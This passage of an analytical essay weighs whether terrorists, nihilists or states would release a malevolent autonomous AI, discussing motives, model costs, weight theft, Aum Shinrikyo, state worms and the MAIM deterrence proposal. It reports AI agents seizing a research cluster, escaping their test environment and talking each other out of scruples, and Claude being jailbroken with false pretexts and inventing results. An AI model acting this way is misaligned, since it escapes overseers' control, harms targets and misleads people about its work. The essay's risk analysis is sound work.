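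The FBI now uses the category "nihilistic violent extremists" for people who commit crimes mainly out of hatred of society at large and want to bring about its collapse through indiscriminate chaos. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, rates them and apocalyptic cults as a bigger biological weapons threat than conventional terrorist groups. Nihilists have no supporters, so they don't have to worry, as a conventional group does, about killing their own.

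Someone with a grudge may not want to kill anyone. In 2004 Marvin Heemeyer, a welder who had lost a long zoning dispute with his town in Colorado, fitted a bulldozer with armour and drove it through a series of buildings for more than two hours. Then he shot himself. Nobody else died, and some sympathisers said he had taken care not to hurt people. By then the threat of punishment no longer deterred him. An AI that destroyed records or shut down a power grid might suit someone like him better than one that killed.

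Torres suspects that this type, people with private grievances, has the most potential members. They are also the hardest to spot in advance, because they need not belong to any group.

### People who think AI should replace humans

Some people would not regard the end of human control as a loss. Hendrycks and colleagues quote two AI scientists to this effect. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked why the most intelligent beings should not become the most powerful. Jürgen Schmidhuber, known for his early work on neural networks, has said that humans will not remain the crown of creation in the long run, and that he finds this acceptable.

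Neither remark calls for harming anyone. A person can expect machines to succeed us one day, and even look forward to it, without wanting to hurt anyone. Both men also state their views publicly, whereas people planning a massacre usually hide their intentions. Torres's typology has no category for people who would kill on behalf of AI, and Kallenborn and Ackerman do not include the idea among the motives they list for existential terrorism.

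Approval of succession could still matter indirectly. Unlike most people, a few enthusiasts would count the chance of an AI takeover as a benefit of releasing a system rather than a drawback. A developer who thinks like this may be less careful about what he releases, though his system would be malevolent only if he knew it would do serious harm.

### People who expect to stay in control

A would-be dictator wants to live, and he wants humanity to survive so that he has people to rule. Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest that such a person, perhaps the leader of an extremist group or an erratic technology billionaire, might still release a superintelligence (an AI better than humans at every intellectual task) because he believes it shares his ideology. He thinks the risk that it will kill him or end humanity is close to zero.

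People who build weapons sometimes underestimate them. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The scientists calculated that the bomb would yield 6 megatons, and 8 at most. It yielded 15, because a form of lithium they had expected to be inert contributed more energy than the form they were counting on. The blast destroyed much of their equipment, and the fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists meant these people no harm, so the case is evidence about overconfidence rather than malice. But they were some of the best physicists in the world, and an armed group with a modified AI would know much less about its weapon.

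Overconfident creators are probably the largest group, because they don't need an unusual attitude to death. They are also the only group that better evidence of the danger might stop.

### Kallenborn and Ackerman's three pathways

Kallenborn and Ackerman asked whether any of these people could succeed. They define existential terrorism as action by a group or individual outside government that might, intentionally or not, wipe out humanity or cause civilisation to collapse worldwide. Out of eight billion people, they write, at least a handful will almost certainly decide that exterminating humanity is the answer to their problems.

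Kallenborn and Ackerman find it somewhat reassuring that a lone individual would have much more difficulty releasing such an AI than a group would. Severe depression, trauma or delusions might make one person want everybody dead, but they do not help that person recruit others. A group needs a shared ideology, and very few ideologies call for the end of the world. The three they consider most plausible are cathartic utopianism, extreme environmentalism and a strong form of negative utilitarianism.

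Autonomous AI makes this less reassuring. Byman and Subrahmanian point out that AI lets individuals and small groups do jobs that used to need more people, money and expertise. If agents can do the work of accomplices, their owner no longer has to find several people who share his views.

Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three ways in which terrorists could bring about an existential catastrophe.

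- Existential attack: terrorists cause the catastrophe themselves. They might spread an engineered disease or release a superintelligence or self-replicating nanorobots. They might also trick nuclear powers into a war, for example by faking signs of an incoming missile strike.
- Existential spoiler: terrorists sabotage the defence against some other danger. They might blow up the rocket that was going to deflect an asteroid, or remove the safeguards from someone else's superintelligence.
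- Systemic harm: terrorists carry out a smaller attack, and the reaction to it makes a catastrophe more likely. A government may neglect other dangers for years while it hunts the attackers, or ban research that it later needs.

Releasing a malevolent AI would usually be an existential attack, which demands far more skill and money than terrorists have had. The researchers add that safety standards would help little, because a terrorist can ignore them. Spoilers, which sabotage defenses against a catastrophe, and systemic harm may require only modest abilities but depend heavily on luck. For example, blowing up a rocket meant to deflect an asteroid does nothing unless an asteroid is already on its way.

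In one of their examples of systemic harm, a state responds to a major attack by hastily removing the safeguards from a superintelligence so that it can hunt down the group responsible, and the system becomes a threat to everyone. The example involves no undeterred terrorist, and the attackers may have had an ordinary political grievance and no interest in AI.

They conclude that several violent groups have wanted to do existential harm to humanity, but that their ambition has vastly exceeded their capability. They think success is possible in theory but extremely unlikely in the near to medium term. Ackerman told Stone (2023), in *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*, that there are definitely people who would like to destroy humanity, but that he wouldn't lose sleep over it at the moment. He thought creating a malevolent AI for the purpose would be "extremely difficult",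 because no AI could yet destroy humanity on its own, and one that could might be five years away, fifty years away, or impossible.

Both judgements date from 2023. The study's findings about ambition should still hold, since people's motives change slowly. But its findings about capability are based on the technology of the time and on attempts that failed, and the researchers caution that a successful attack might look quite different.

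### The apocalyptic residual

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people "who would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves". He argues that any randomly chosen person has some small chance of doing something terrible out of hatred, revenge, mental illness or curiosity, or as part of an extortion scheme, so if enough people have the means, somebody will do it.

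Bostrom illustrates this with an imaginary history in which anyone could make an atomic bomb out of glass, metal and a battery. One such bomb could not destroy civilisation, but hundreds of people might each destroy a city. In another example, five semi-skilled people need a year to make a germ that can kill billions. That is much harder than making the bomb, but only one team has to succeed, and he expects that civilisation would probably last no more than a few years. A very destructive technology can therefore be too dangerous to have around even if it is fairly hard to use.

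The arithmetic is simple. If each of N people with access has a chance p of attempting a release in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one attempt is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose p, the chance that a person attempts a release, is one in a million. The last column of the table shows how the result changes if a release takes two willing people.

| People with access | Chance of at least one willing person in a year | Chance of at least two willing people in a year |
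|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 1 in 2 million |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 26% |

If 1,000 people could release such an AI, the chance that any of them would try within a decade is about 1%. With a million people, an attempt is more likely than not in the first year. If an AI laboratory keeps a model's weights on its own computers, the number of people who could release it might be in the hundreds or thousands. If the laboratory publishes the weights, that number includes everyone who can download the model and has the skill and hardware to use it.

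A rule that requires two people to act together helps a great deal when few people have access and much less when many do. The benefit may be smaller in practice than in the last column, because people influence each other's decisions. A charismatic leader can recruit followers, as Aum's did, and Bostrom expects one well-publicised attack to give other people the idea.

The sum counts attempts, most of which might fail, and leaves out accidents. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, did a similar calculation for accidents, in which 500 people each have a doomsday button and a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. The chance of disaster within ten years is 99%. This is much higher than in the first row of the table because Torres assumed accidents are about a thousand times more likely than the deliberate attempts here.

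The answer depends on p, which can change. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom says little about what puts someone into the residual. He thinks that totalitarian regimes and ideologies account for many of its members, and that governments could shrink it by resisting those regimes and ideologies and by deradicalising people. His main example is a character in a Chinese science fiction novel who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A fictional case proves very little about real terrorists, though it is plausible that cruelty produces some of the people who want revenge on everyone.

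### Where are all the mass murderers?

The obvious objection is that one in a million is far too high. Most terrorists want political results that depend on people surviving. As Torres points out, the Irish Republican Army could not have united Ireland by destroying the world. Nor could the Islamic State rule the Middle East if everyone there were dead. Byman and Subrahmanian add that most terrorist organisations have shown little interest in biological weapons that could kill on a massive scale, even when they wanted to kill many civilians.

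A stronger version of the objection draws on the essayist Gwern, who argues in *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* and *Terrorism Is Not Effective* that terrorists are remarkably bad at causing harm. In the online discussion *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety*, one participant cites both essays against the fear that somebody will build a malevolent AI. The participant argues that a person who wanted to cause as much suffering as possible, and would sacrifice a great deal to do it, already has far more effective options than a mass shooting. Since we almost never see anyone take them, the participant concludes that such people hardly exist.

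The person who had started the discussion replied that the right comparison was to mass shooters and serial killers, not terrorists. Such people hurt others because they want to hurt them, and they accept prison or death as a consequence. Terrorists usually want some political change and might stop once they got it.

Another participant answered that mass shooters do not fit the description either. Citing a summary of a US Department of Justice study, he wrote that they typically have a violent and traumatic past, go through a short crisis and have access to a gun. Hardly any seem to have an abstract wish to maximise suffering. The first writer conceded the point but argued that for most of history no individual could have destroyed the world, so we have little idea how many would have tried, and among eight billion people it might take only one.

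This reply is too quick. If one person in a million attempted the deadliest act within reach each year, the world would see about 8,000 attempts a year, far more than anyone has recorded. If the true figure were eight, then p, the chance that a given person makes such an attempt in a year, would be one in a billion. Among a million people with access to a dangerous AI, the chance of an attempt would be only 0.1% a year. The rarity of such attempts is a good reason to think that p is tiny for people picked at random.

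But the record reflects the methods people had, and the more destructive ones were difficult to use. Byman and Subrahmanian explain that terrorists prefer guns and familiar bombs, which account for more than 80% of attacks over the past decade, because they work. An elaborate plot may fail and expose the whole group. Some people may have used guns because they could not manage anything deadlier. Harris and Klebold tried to blow up a cafeteria, and they killed 13 people rather than many more mostly because their bombs were badly made.

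More people would probably try to build and release a malevolent AI if it became easier. People who would never spend a year on it in a secret laboratory might set up something like ChaosGPT one evening when they were upset.

More people would also be willing to release a malevolent AI if the attack seemed survivable. Bostrom compares his battery bombs with malicious hacking, which people already do for money, politics or curiosity. Hackers have shut down city services and demanded ransoms to restore them. Bostrom thinks far fewer people would be willing to use or threaten to use a nuclear weapon. By the same reasoning, the one-in-a-billion figure may be about right for an AI that could kill everyone but much too low for one that could close a city's hospitals.

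## Whether a small group could obtain and run one

The third premise of the reassuring answer is that people who don't mind the danger lack the means. To obtain a harmful autonomous AI, a small group would have to train one from scratch, steal the weights of a company's model, or download an open-weight model and give it new goals. Training costs far more than terrorist groups can normally raise, and theft takes skills that few of them have shown. Downloading is free, so the premise holds only while open-weight models remain too weak to cause a catastrophe.

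### Training one from nothing

Özkural wrote in 2014 that nothing smaller than a very large nation could pay for a "rapid technological evolution" in which AI improves at a runaway pace. He doubted that any one nation could bring this about, because experiments and manufacturing would slow it down, and he expected the whole world to take part in developing the technology. He wasn't estimating the price of a single harmful system, but his remark fits a common assumption that powerful AI will belong only to those who can afford to develop it.

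Private companies now train the most capable models, known as frontier models, so training one no longer requires a nation's budget, but it is still extremely expensive. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do the calculations. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost between $300 million and $3 billion. Renting 10,000 of them for three months at $3 an hour each would still cost about $65 million, and the rental company would probably want to know who the customer was.

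The group would also need people who know how to train such a model. Barnett notes that so few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier that a government might struggle to recruit the best of them in secret. A terrorist group would find it much harder.

These costs fall over time because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the number of chips needed falls at the same rate and training time stays the same, a model that needs C chips today will need C/gᵗ chips after t years, where g is the yearly factor. The table starts from a model that needs 100,000 chips.

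| Chips needed for the same ability | Wait if g = 3 | Wait if g = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 1 | 10.5 years | 2.8 years |

The two columns differ so much that the table is hardly a forecast. It also assumes that the savings continue down to one chip, which nobody has shown. Even so, a group that can't train a dangerous model today may be able to train an equally capable one later without becoming richer. By then others would have much stronger models, including for defence, and the group could probably have downloaded something just as good years earlier.

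### Stealing the weights

A group that stole a model's weights would not have to pay to train it. Barnett puts the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying that much over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. Companies rarely publish the size of their closed models, but Barnett thinks frontier models in general are small enough to run on a modest cluster of chips.

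A developer also has to guard many copies of the weights, because training spreads copies over many chips and engineers save more during the process. Barnett adds that a developer could extract weights from secure hardware much more easily than an outsider could. The same should be true of an employee with the right access, so one accomplice inside the company could be enough for a group to obtain the weights.

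Without an accomplice, a small group would need hackers who could defeat a rich technology company's security. Terrorists have a poor record in cyberattacks. In 2009 President Obama warned that al-Qaeda and other groups wanted to launch one on the United States. Seventeen years later, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, could not identify any destructive cyberattack that anyone can confidently attribute to a terrorist organisation. Secretly copying a file is different from wrecking a network, but it requires many of the same skills.

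In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents took full control of one of its research clusters, but they had two advantages that a terrorist group would lack: they were running on some of the most capable models in the world, and they were already inside OpenAI's network. Their success therefore doesn't show that theft would be easier for such a group than this record implies.

A group might not have to steal a model itself. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on the message board 4chan. Barnett thinks the authorities might be able to stop a set of weights from spreading if only a few people hold it, but could hardly ever verify that no other copies existed. A criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service could also steal a model for its own purposes and then fail to guard it. The third premise therefore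 depends on the security of everyone who holds a copy, including those who stole it.

### Modifying an open-weight model

A small group doesn't have to pay to train a model, because it can download an open-weight one for free. Byman and Subrahmanian of CSIS counted 368,944 downloadable text-generating models on Hugging Face on 26 May 2026. They expect terrorists to rely overwhelmingly on commercial and open models rather than build their own. Many independent developers have little reason to add protections, so even a mediocre programmer can turn one of their models into an extremist chatbot.

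*Terrorist Exploitation of AI* (Cook, Klein and Molas, 2024) reports that by the autumn of 2024 some extremist groups had used open models to build chatbots that promoted violence or imitated its victims. These were propaganda tools rather than autonomous agents, but their makers had already made someone else's model serve a harmful purpose, which is part of what a malevolent AI requires.

The group also has to run the model. Barnett says that a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. If the weights take up one terabyte and each chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, six chips would hold the weights with little room to spare, so the group might use eight. At an assumed rent of $4 an hour per chip, eight chips would cost $768 a day, or about $280,000 a year. A small armed group could afford that, and so could many individuals for a week or two. Smaller models need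 only one chip.

Giving a model harmful goals takes little skill. The user behind ChaosGPT did it by typing a few lines. Retraining a model to pursue such goals more reliably takes experience in machine learning, which thousands of people have. Someone working from a garage can now get a finished model for free, though Özkural was right that nobody could fund the development of advanced AI from there.

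### How far open models trail

The main obstacle is therefore the quality of the available models. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the gap was four to seven months on cyber tasks, which involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems.

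Both figures are shorter than the time most governments need to pass a law. They may somewhat understate how far open models lag, since developers can train a model to do well on the kinds of test researchers use, and it may then do worse on unfamiliar work. The gap could widen if the leading open developers stopped publishing their best models.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. If open models trail by four to seven months in this kind of hacking, they should match those agents between November 2026 and February 2027. The date could be later, because an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and researchers usually measure these gaps from a model's release.

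The attack also involved about 1,200 agents. If one eight-chip machine could run 50 agents at a time, the swarm would need 24 machines. At the same assumed rent, they would cost about $18,000 a day, or $110,000 for six days. This is a guess at the computing bill and leaves out the skill needed to set up the swarm. But it suggests that the cost wouldn't stop a well-funded group, though it might stop a lone individual.

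Agents at that level would probably not cause a catastrophe. They broke into a company and took some data, which is far short of shutting down a country's hospitals, let alone killing most people. In October 2024 Cook and colleagues wrote that AI systems could do many simple tasks on their own but struggled with tasks that took many steps. Less than two years later, OpenAI's agents kept up a hacking campaign for days. Barnett thinks companies could soon build catastrophically dangerous models. If he is right and developers keep publishing models at the present rate, a small group might wait less than a year for one.

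### Aum Shinrikyo

A group that obtains a weapon may still fail to use it effectively. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway, is the best-known example, because it had far more money and talent than most terrorist groups.

Shoko Asahara founded Aum Shinrikyo in the 1980s. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 followers in Japan and perhaps three times as many in Russia. Estimates of its wealth range from several hundred million dollars to more than a billion, much of it from members' donations and businesses such as computer shops. Its many scientists and engineers included Seiichi Endo, who had studied virology, and Masami Tsuchiya, an organic chemist.

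The cult tried biological weapons first. In 1990 it tried to spread botulinum toxin, a deadly poison that bacteria produce, from vehicles driving around Tokyo. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of one of its buildings in the city. Neighbours complained about the smell, but again nobody became ill. The cult had grown a harmless strain that vets use to vaccinate animals.

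Aum Shinrikyo had more success with chemical weapons, though much less than it hoped. It built a factory to make the nerve agent sarin by the ton, but the factory never worked as planned. In June 1994 members released sarin from a truck in the city of Matsumoto, aiming at judges who were hearing a lawsuit against the cult, and killed eight people. The following March, the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, expected a police raid and ordered an attack in Tokyo. His chemists hurriedly made an impure batch. On 20 March five members punctured bags of it on five subway trains. Thirteen people died and thousands sought medical treatment. Police raided the cult's premises two days later.

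Aum's two sarin attacks killed 21 people after years of work and tens of millions of dollars in spending. A month after the Tokyo attack, Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb he had built with one helper. Aum wanted mass death, and it had money, laboratories, trained staff and several years in which the police largely left it alone. It killed far fewer people than it intended because its members didn't understand their weapons well enough and its leader kept rushing them.

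Aum's failure may not be reassuring about AI, because much of what defeated the group was physical. Its biologists grew the wrong strain and couldn't tell, whereas a group that downloads a model gets an exact copy of the one its developer tested. Running the model takes a few rented chips rather than a factory like the one Aum needed. If an agent fails, its owner can change the instructions and restart it within minutes.

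A group could test its agent on its own computers, but testing it on a real hospital network would risk detection. An agent that does well in tests on the group's computers may still fail against a system it hasn't encountered. The group may also misjudge the agent's abilities, as Aum misjudged its anthrax.

Fear of exposure deters many terrorists from elaborate plots, but it didn't stop Aum. The cult failed repeatedly for several years and carried on, because nobody recognised its biological attacks as attacks. If an AI agent tried and failed to break into a power company, the attempt might look no different from the others the company records every day.

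### Whether AI makes up for missing expertise

If Aum failed for lack of knowledge, a capable AI adviser might have helped. The Department of Homeland Security's threat assessment for 2025 included the risk that militants might use AI to make up for a lack of technical expertise in producing biological or chemical weapons (Fortune, 2025). Evidence on how much such advice helps is also relevant to whether a small group could modify and run an AI system that would otherwise be beyond its abilities.

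The best evidence is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models for advice, while the others had only the ordinary internet. AI help produced no measurable benefit on the main outcome, where 5.2% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the group without it.

This is encouraging, but the percentages represent only 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. By a rough calculation, even if AI doubled a novice's chance of success from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would fail to find a statistically significant difference about seven times in ten. The result is therefore evidence against a dramatic effect but provides little evidence about a moderate one.

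A bigger limitation is that the novices used models from mid-2025, and developers have released much more capable ones since. The trial also tested beginners. An AI adviser may be more useful to people like Aum's scientists, who had laboratory training, went wrong on particular points, and knew enough to ask good questions and carry out the answers. Byman and Subrahmanian report that advanced models increasingly outperform highly trained experts at narrow tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures. They still expect most terrorists to struggle, because biology is unpredictable and the work depends on practical know-how, equipment and materials that a chatbot can't supply.

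The trial is even weaker evidence about autonomous attacks on computers. Its novices had to turn written advice into skilled manual work. An agent breaking into a network carries out each step itself, so the person who launched it may need little skill beyond what it takes to set it up. A lack of practical know-how has held back terrorists' efforts to make biological weapons, but it could be a much smaller obstacle for a malevolent AI that works entirely through computers.

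### What terrorists do with AI now

Even a group that could run such a system might prefer simpler tools. Glazzard and colleagues argue that terrorists generally like tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA controlled its bombs with the Memopark, a small Swiss timer that reminded motorists when their parking was about to run out. Al-Qaeda, by contrast, put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s and has yet to show that it can use them in a serious attack. Broekaret and Clarke likewise describe violent extremists choosing technology that is inexpensive, simple, easy to conceal and available off the shelf. The man who attacked New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 scouted the French Quarter with smart glasses and then drove a rented electric truck into a crowd.

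Their use of AI so far mostly fits the pattern. The Independent (Uganda) (2026) reports that affiliates and supporters of al-Qaeda and the Islamic State use AI for propaganda, recruitment, security and planning. Byman and Subrahmanian cite a November 2025 bombing in Delhi. Indian investigators reportedly said afterward that the main suspect had used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to make low-level attackers somewhat more competent but not to produce a wave of sophisticated attacks.

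Glazzard and colleagues were even more sceptical in May 2026. They found limited evidence that AI had made terrorists more capable of carrying out attacks. They also mentioned an unpublished paper by the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer, who thought jihadists appeared not to be using generative AI, because they had no operational need for it.

Two months later, research from Nigeria suggested that this was too confident. Antonia Juelich, who is affiliated with Cambridge University, studied Boko Haram and its rival offshoot, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP). ADF Magazine reports that she interviewed 27 former members, including mid-level commanders and technical specialists, who told her AI had helped with planning attacks, fixing weapons and designing explosive devices. Users had got round some of the models' safeguards.

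Both groups had set up dedicated AI units and organised training. Trainers gathered "the top people in a room" and demonstrated the technology on a big screen, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Juelich told AFP that terrorist groups had adopted AI much faster and more systematically than researchers had thought, as eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports.

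When trenches around military bases held up ISWAP's attacks, its commanders used AI to work out how fighters could jump them on motorcycles, copying a stunt from a film. The Decoder reports that eight made the jump and 18 died in training. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* reports Juelich's finding that the groups used AI as an "operational assistant", to answer everyday questions and improve what they already did. Some former members said that their group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, but its use of AI remained conventional.

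Her interviewees had last been involved with the groups in 2024, so they were describing older chatbots. This evidence shows that two armed groups in a poor region, under constant military pressure, could organise themselves to learn a new technology within about two years of ChatGPT's release. It doesn't show a terrorist group running an autonomous AI with harmful goals, but it does make it unwise to assume that terrorists will ignore autonomous agents once ordinary businesses use them routinely.

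Glazzard and colleagues suggest judging a technology's appeal to terrorists by its capability, availability and effect. Open-weight agents are already readily available. Their capability is doubtful, because an agent that strays from its task is less useful than a bomb. Their effect may be the biggest drawback for a group with a political cause, since terrorism is meant to send a message. If a hospital's computers fail and nobody can tell whether a terrorist, a criminal gang or a faulty update is responsible, that message may not get through. The group could claim responsibility, but it couldn't call off the agent in return for a concession.

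Nihilists and apocalyptic cults have less reason to care about any of this, and some would be content with anonymous destruction. Aum spent years on germs and nerve agents, although ordinary explosives would probably have killed more people. A cult similarly drawn to exotic weapons could now obtain and run an open-weight agent for much less than Aum spent on its sarin factory, but with the models available in 2026 it would probably do less harm than it intended, as Aum did.

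## Whether major powers would hold back themselves

A major power faces few of the obstacles that defeated Aum Shinrikyo. It has the money, engineers and computers to build a harmful autonomous AI, and it can test the system for years in secret. If it never releases one, it will be because its leaders chose not to.

Like any creator of a malevolent autonomous AI, a major power would risk harm from the system itself and from anyone who traced it back to them. Major powers also have more to lose than most creators, because they can't hide their ports, cities and power stations the way a terrorist can hide. Such an AI would also be of little use to an army that wants to take a town or force a concession, because nobody could aim it at a chosen target.

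President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on behalf of the United States in November 1969, saying they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". No treaty required him to give them up. The United States lost little by doing so, since it had nuclear weapons, which it could aim, and germ weapons were cheap enough for weaker countries to copy. Still, a superpower gave up a whole class of weapons partly because they might spread out of control, and I know of no better precedent for this kind of restraint.

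### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union had the same reasons for restraint but pursued biological weapons anyway. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs as weapons. The convention did not provide for inspections. Within about two years the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that secretly worked on weapons while publicly making medicines. Biopreparat and the army's laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people.

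Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that the Soviet Union kept tons of smallpox virus for use against American cities in an all-out war. Nobody can check all of his figures. Smallpox passes from person to person and killed about three in ten people who caught it. After the world eradicated the disease and countries stopped vaccinating, an outbreak from an attack would have been harder to contain in the Soviet Union as well as in America.

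In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Western governments had suspected this, but they learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only in 1989, when one of its senior scientists defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, another senior scientist in the programme, wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were also cheating on the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons.

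Moscow therefore spent almost twenty years building weapons that could have infected its own people, in breach of a treaty it had signed. But there is no firm evidence that it used them on an enemy in that time. Its leaders did hold back from that, and by Alibek's account they were saving the smallpox for a war in which both sides would have been firing nuclear missiles anyway.

A hostile AI would be harder to contain than a biological weapon. Smallpox stays in a freezer until someone removes it, but a spy can copy a trained model in a few hours, and OpenAI's agents left their test environment in July 2026 without anyone letting them out. Such an AI would also be easier to build in secret. Biopreparat needed a cover story for its factories, but a government could train hostile agents in an ordinary data centre with methods companies use every day. Soviet planners could vaccinate their own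 troops before an attack, but no equivalent protection exists against a hostile AI.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another, are a closer parallel to a released AI, and states have released them.

On 12 May 2017 the WannaCry worm began encrypting files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanding a ransom of at least $300 for each. In England it disrupted about a third of the health service's hospital trusts, and the National Audit Office estimated that they cancelled 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. The attackers collected roughly $140,000, while the risk-modelling company Cyence thought worldwide losses might reach $4 billion. The worm also knocked out electronic payments at petrol stations in China, North Korea's main ally.

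Even if a state never releases its own weapon, others can obtain it and release it. WannaCry spread with the help of EternalBlue, attack code that the US National Security Agency had kept for its own use. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the code and published it in April 2017, and within three months two other governments had put it into worms.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. According to American prosecutors, Russian military intelligence officers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, a tax program that many Ukrainian businesses used. It looked like ransomware, but paying the ransom did not restore the files. It spread beyond Ukraine within hours through the networks of international companies. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and the drug maker Merck $870 million, and the White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya also infected companies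 in Russia, including the steelmaker Evraz and the state-controlled oil company Rosneft, which said it avoided a stoppage by switching to a backup system.

This is the most awkward precedent for the premise. A nuclear power released a self-spreading program that it could not recall, and the program hit firms in its own country. Moscow denied responsibility and was punished mainly with sanctions and with criminal charges against six officers, whom it will not hand over. By the creator's inequality, the expected loss was small enough to accept. Perhaps the officers foresaw the harm to Russian firms and didn't mind it, or they misjudged their own weapon.

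The worms are only partly comparable to AI, because both followed fixed instructions. They could enter only by methods their programmers had given them, and Microsoft had patched the flaw behind EternalBlue two months before WannaCry appeared. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, halted most of WannaCry's spread by registering a web address that the worm checked before it ran. An AI agent could look for another way in, so it could do far more damage, and a state would have more reason to fear it.

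A state might, however, expect to aim an AI agent better than a worm. Stuxnet, a worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, infected about 100,000 computers but damaged only centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, because its programmers had written it to recognise that equipment. A government that trusted its agents to be as selective might release them quite readily. In OpenAI's swarm, agents talked each other out of their scruples, which suggests that this trust would be misplaced.

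### A spying campaign run by AI agents

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which it called GTG-1002, but China denied this. The hackers persuaded Claude to help by telling it that it was running defensive tests for a security firm, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked innocent.

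Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve moving from scanning a network to attacking it, and to decide which data to steal. Some outside security experts complained that the report left out the technical traces needed to check these claims.

The group delegated most of its labour but kept the decisions. Nor had it released an AI beyond anyone's control, since Anthropic could close the accounts, and did. This is only weak evidence that states want weapons they can control. Spies have a special reason to supervise their AI agents closely, because a conspicuous attack exposes them. A state that wanted to wreck a power grid during a war would care much less about being noticed. Someone also had to check Claude's results because it made things up, sometimes claiming to have found passwords that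 did not work. The need for checking will shrink as agents become more reliable.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

An AI that would let one country dominate all the others is far more serious than a worm or a spying campaign. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would stop each other from building one. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

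The argument begins with a state that races for a "strategic monopoly", a lead in AI so large that other countries are at its mercy. The state's fastest route would be to have AI systems do the AI research, so that each generation designs the next. In the paper's example, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each work about 100 times as fast as a human. Even if research sped up only tenfold overall, a decade of progress would take a year.

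Rivals would have two things to fear from such a project. If the racing state lost control of its system, the system might threaten everyone. If the state kept control, it could dictate terms to everyone. In both cases the rivals have a motive to wreck the project before it is finished, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe how they might go about it:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing and where.
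2. Insiders or hackers quietly spoil the training data, the weights or the chips. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the damage may pass for bad luck.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling or the power plants that supply it.
4. Missiles or saboteurs destroy the data centre.
5. The rival threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The racing state could bury its data centres. According to the paper, this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff, and a government that expects to lose its project should not start it.

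All this depends on what rivals can see. If a rival has an 80% chance of spotting the project in time and an 80% chance of then attacking it successfully, it has a 64% chance of stopping the project. If both chances are 50%, the chance of stopping it falls to 25%, and a government might accept that risk to dominate the rest of the world.

Rivals also have to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers, or they may attack the wrong one. The racing state, in turn, has to know that its rivals are watching and ready to act. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to spell out which acts would provoke which response. They suggest that governments threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, and that AI systems might one day inspect a rival's code and report only whether it keeps to agreed limits.

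### Whether the threat would work

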